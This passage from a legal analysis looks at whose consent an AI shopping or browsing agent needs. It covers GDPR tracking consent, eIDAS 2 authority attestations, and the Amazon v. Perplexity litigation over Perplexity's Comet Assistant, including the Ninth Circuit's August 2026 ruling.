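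Courts generally treat what a human agent learns as known to the principal, and defenders of the agent's click could cite that rule. But the rule mostly protects outsiders from principals who would otherwise deny knowing what their agents knew. Applying it here would turn a safeguard for Nina against her, by letting the website claim that she knew what her agent had learned. The GDPR does let parents consent for their young children, but parents have legal duties to those children.

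The messenger reading seems right only when the user has already decided about a particular company and purpose, so that the agent fills in neither. A click based only on predicted consent would also fail, because Nina hasn't expressed anything. Refusing is much simpler, because an agent that rejects all optional tracking doesn't need to prove anyone's consent.

Websites often can't tell whether a person or an agent clicked. In a sale, a shop that reasonably relies on appearances may be able to enforce the contract. But reasonable reliance doesn't replace missing consent to tracking, so a company may have to stop using data it believed it had permission to use. Websites therefore have a good reason to want agents to identify themselves.

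Suppose Nina's agent accepts tracking on 30 websites while comparing flights, with one click on each. The websites must make withdrawing consent just as easy, but Nina can't withdraw it from sites she doesn't know about. The duty falls on the companies that use her data, and it doesn't clearly require the agent's developer to keep a list of the sites for her. Withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier use of her data unlawful if her consent was valid at the time.

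### What eIDAS 2 attestations would add

The EU's updated digital identity rules (eIDAS 2) would give agents a standard way to prove their authority. They create a digital wallet that can hold electronic attestations, which are verifiable statements about a person. Rida's example is an attestation that "X may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A website could check the limit and its duration before accepting an order. It could not reject the attestation just because it is electronic, and some attestations would have the same legal effect as paper ones.

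AP2's mandates already record similar limits, so the attestation mainly adds legal recognition across the EU. This could help the user as well as the shop. In most European civil law, an act beyond a representative's powers does not bind the principal unless the representative had apparent authority. If the attestation states a limit of €100, a shop that accepts an order for €300 will find it hard to argue that it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend that much. But as with a mandate, the attestation also makes an order for €80 harder to dispute, even if Nina has since told the agent not to buy.

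An attestation proves that someone granted a power, but not that she was informed about each use of it. One that reads "may accept tracking on behalf of Y" would not solve the GDPR problem. An attestation also doesn't determine who pays when an agent stays within its limits but buys the wrong thing. Rida would look to the company that designed a misleading checkout page, which may have broken the EU's ban on deceptive interfaces, or to the tool's provider, since European product liability now covers software.

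Rida thinks existing contract law, with better proof of authority, largely covers these cases. The European Commission has been less confident. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reports that the Commission was considering whether to adopt the United Nations' model law on the subject or publish recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

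### When the user agrees and the website objects

So far the permission in question has been Nina's, but a shop also has rights over its own website. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes an AI browser called Comet, is the clearest test of what happens when the two conflict.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a user's behalf. Before the Assistant's release in 2025, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in its store. Perplexity released the Assistant anyway and chose not to send the line of text (a user-agent string) that would have identified it and let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

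In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues, though she had indicated that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on Facebook's earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that sent messages through its users' Facebook accounts. The appeals court in that case compared the users' permission to lending someone the key to a safe deposit box, which doesn't entitle him to return to the bank after it has banned him.

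On 4 August 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) explained that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is only a tool. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. On those facts, the user rather than Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win. The claim under California law failed for the same reason.

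The judges therefore didn't decide whether a user's permission is enough, since Amazon's authorization mattered only if Perplexity had accessed the computers. Their decision concerned only the temporary order, and the case went back to the lower court. Smith left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as accessing Amazon's computers itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

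The ruling depends heavily on how Perplexity built its product. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn’t a Hacker* (2026), summarizing an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that the outcome might change if a company's own servers contacted the website directly. Even if the user gave the same instruction and Amazon made the same objection, the legal answer would depend on which computer sent the request. That may be a sensible way to read a hacking law, especially since Smith worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges, but it makes the case weak evidence about whose consent an agent needs.

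It also moves attention to the user. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) observes that once the law treats access as something a person does, "the challenging part is figuring out which person". If that person is the customer, she may be the one breaking the website's rules.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If that statement was about which computers contact Amazon, the accusation could undermine the fact on which the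 ruling rests.

A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was using its customers' consent to its terms as a reason to refuse the agents they had chosen. The clause may bind even customers who never read it, whether or not they meaningfully consented.

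Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied, in a statement quoted by Customer Experience Dive, that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". Both comparisons have some force. A customer may send an assistant to a shop, but agency law doesn't generally oblige the shop to serve the assistant. Nina can give permission for what is hers to share, such as her money and her order history, but she can't waive Amazon's rights over its own servers, just as Alice couldn't consent for the friends in her photo.

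Contract law gives Amazon a way to enforce those rights, but a contract normally binds only the parties to it. Amazon's conditions therefore apply more easily to its customers than to Perplexity or Meta, unless those companies have also accepted them. Suing customers would be an odd way to settle a dispute with the companies whose agents they use.
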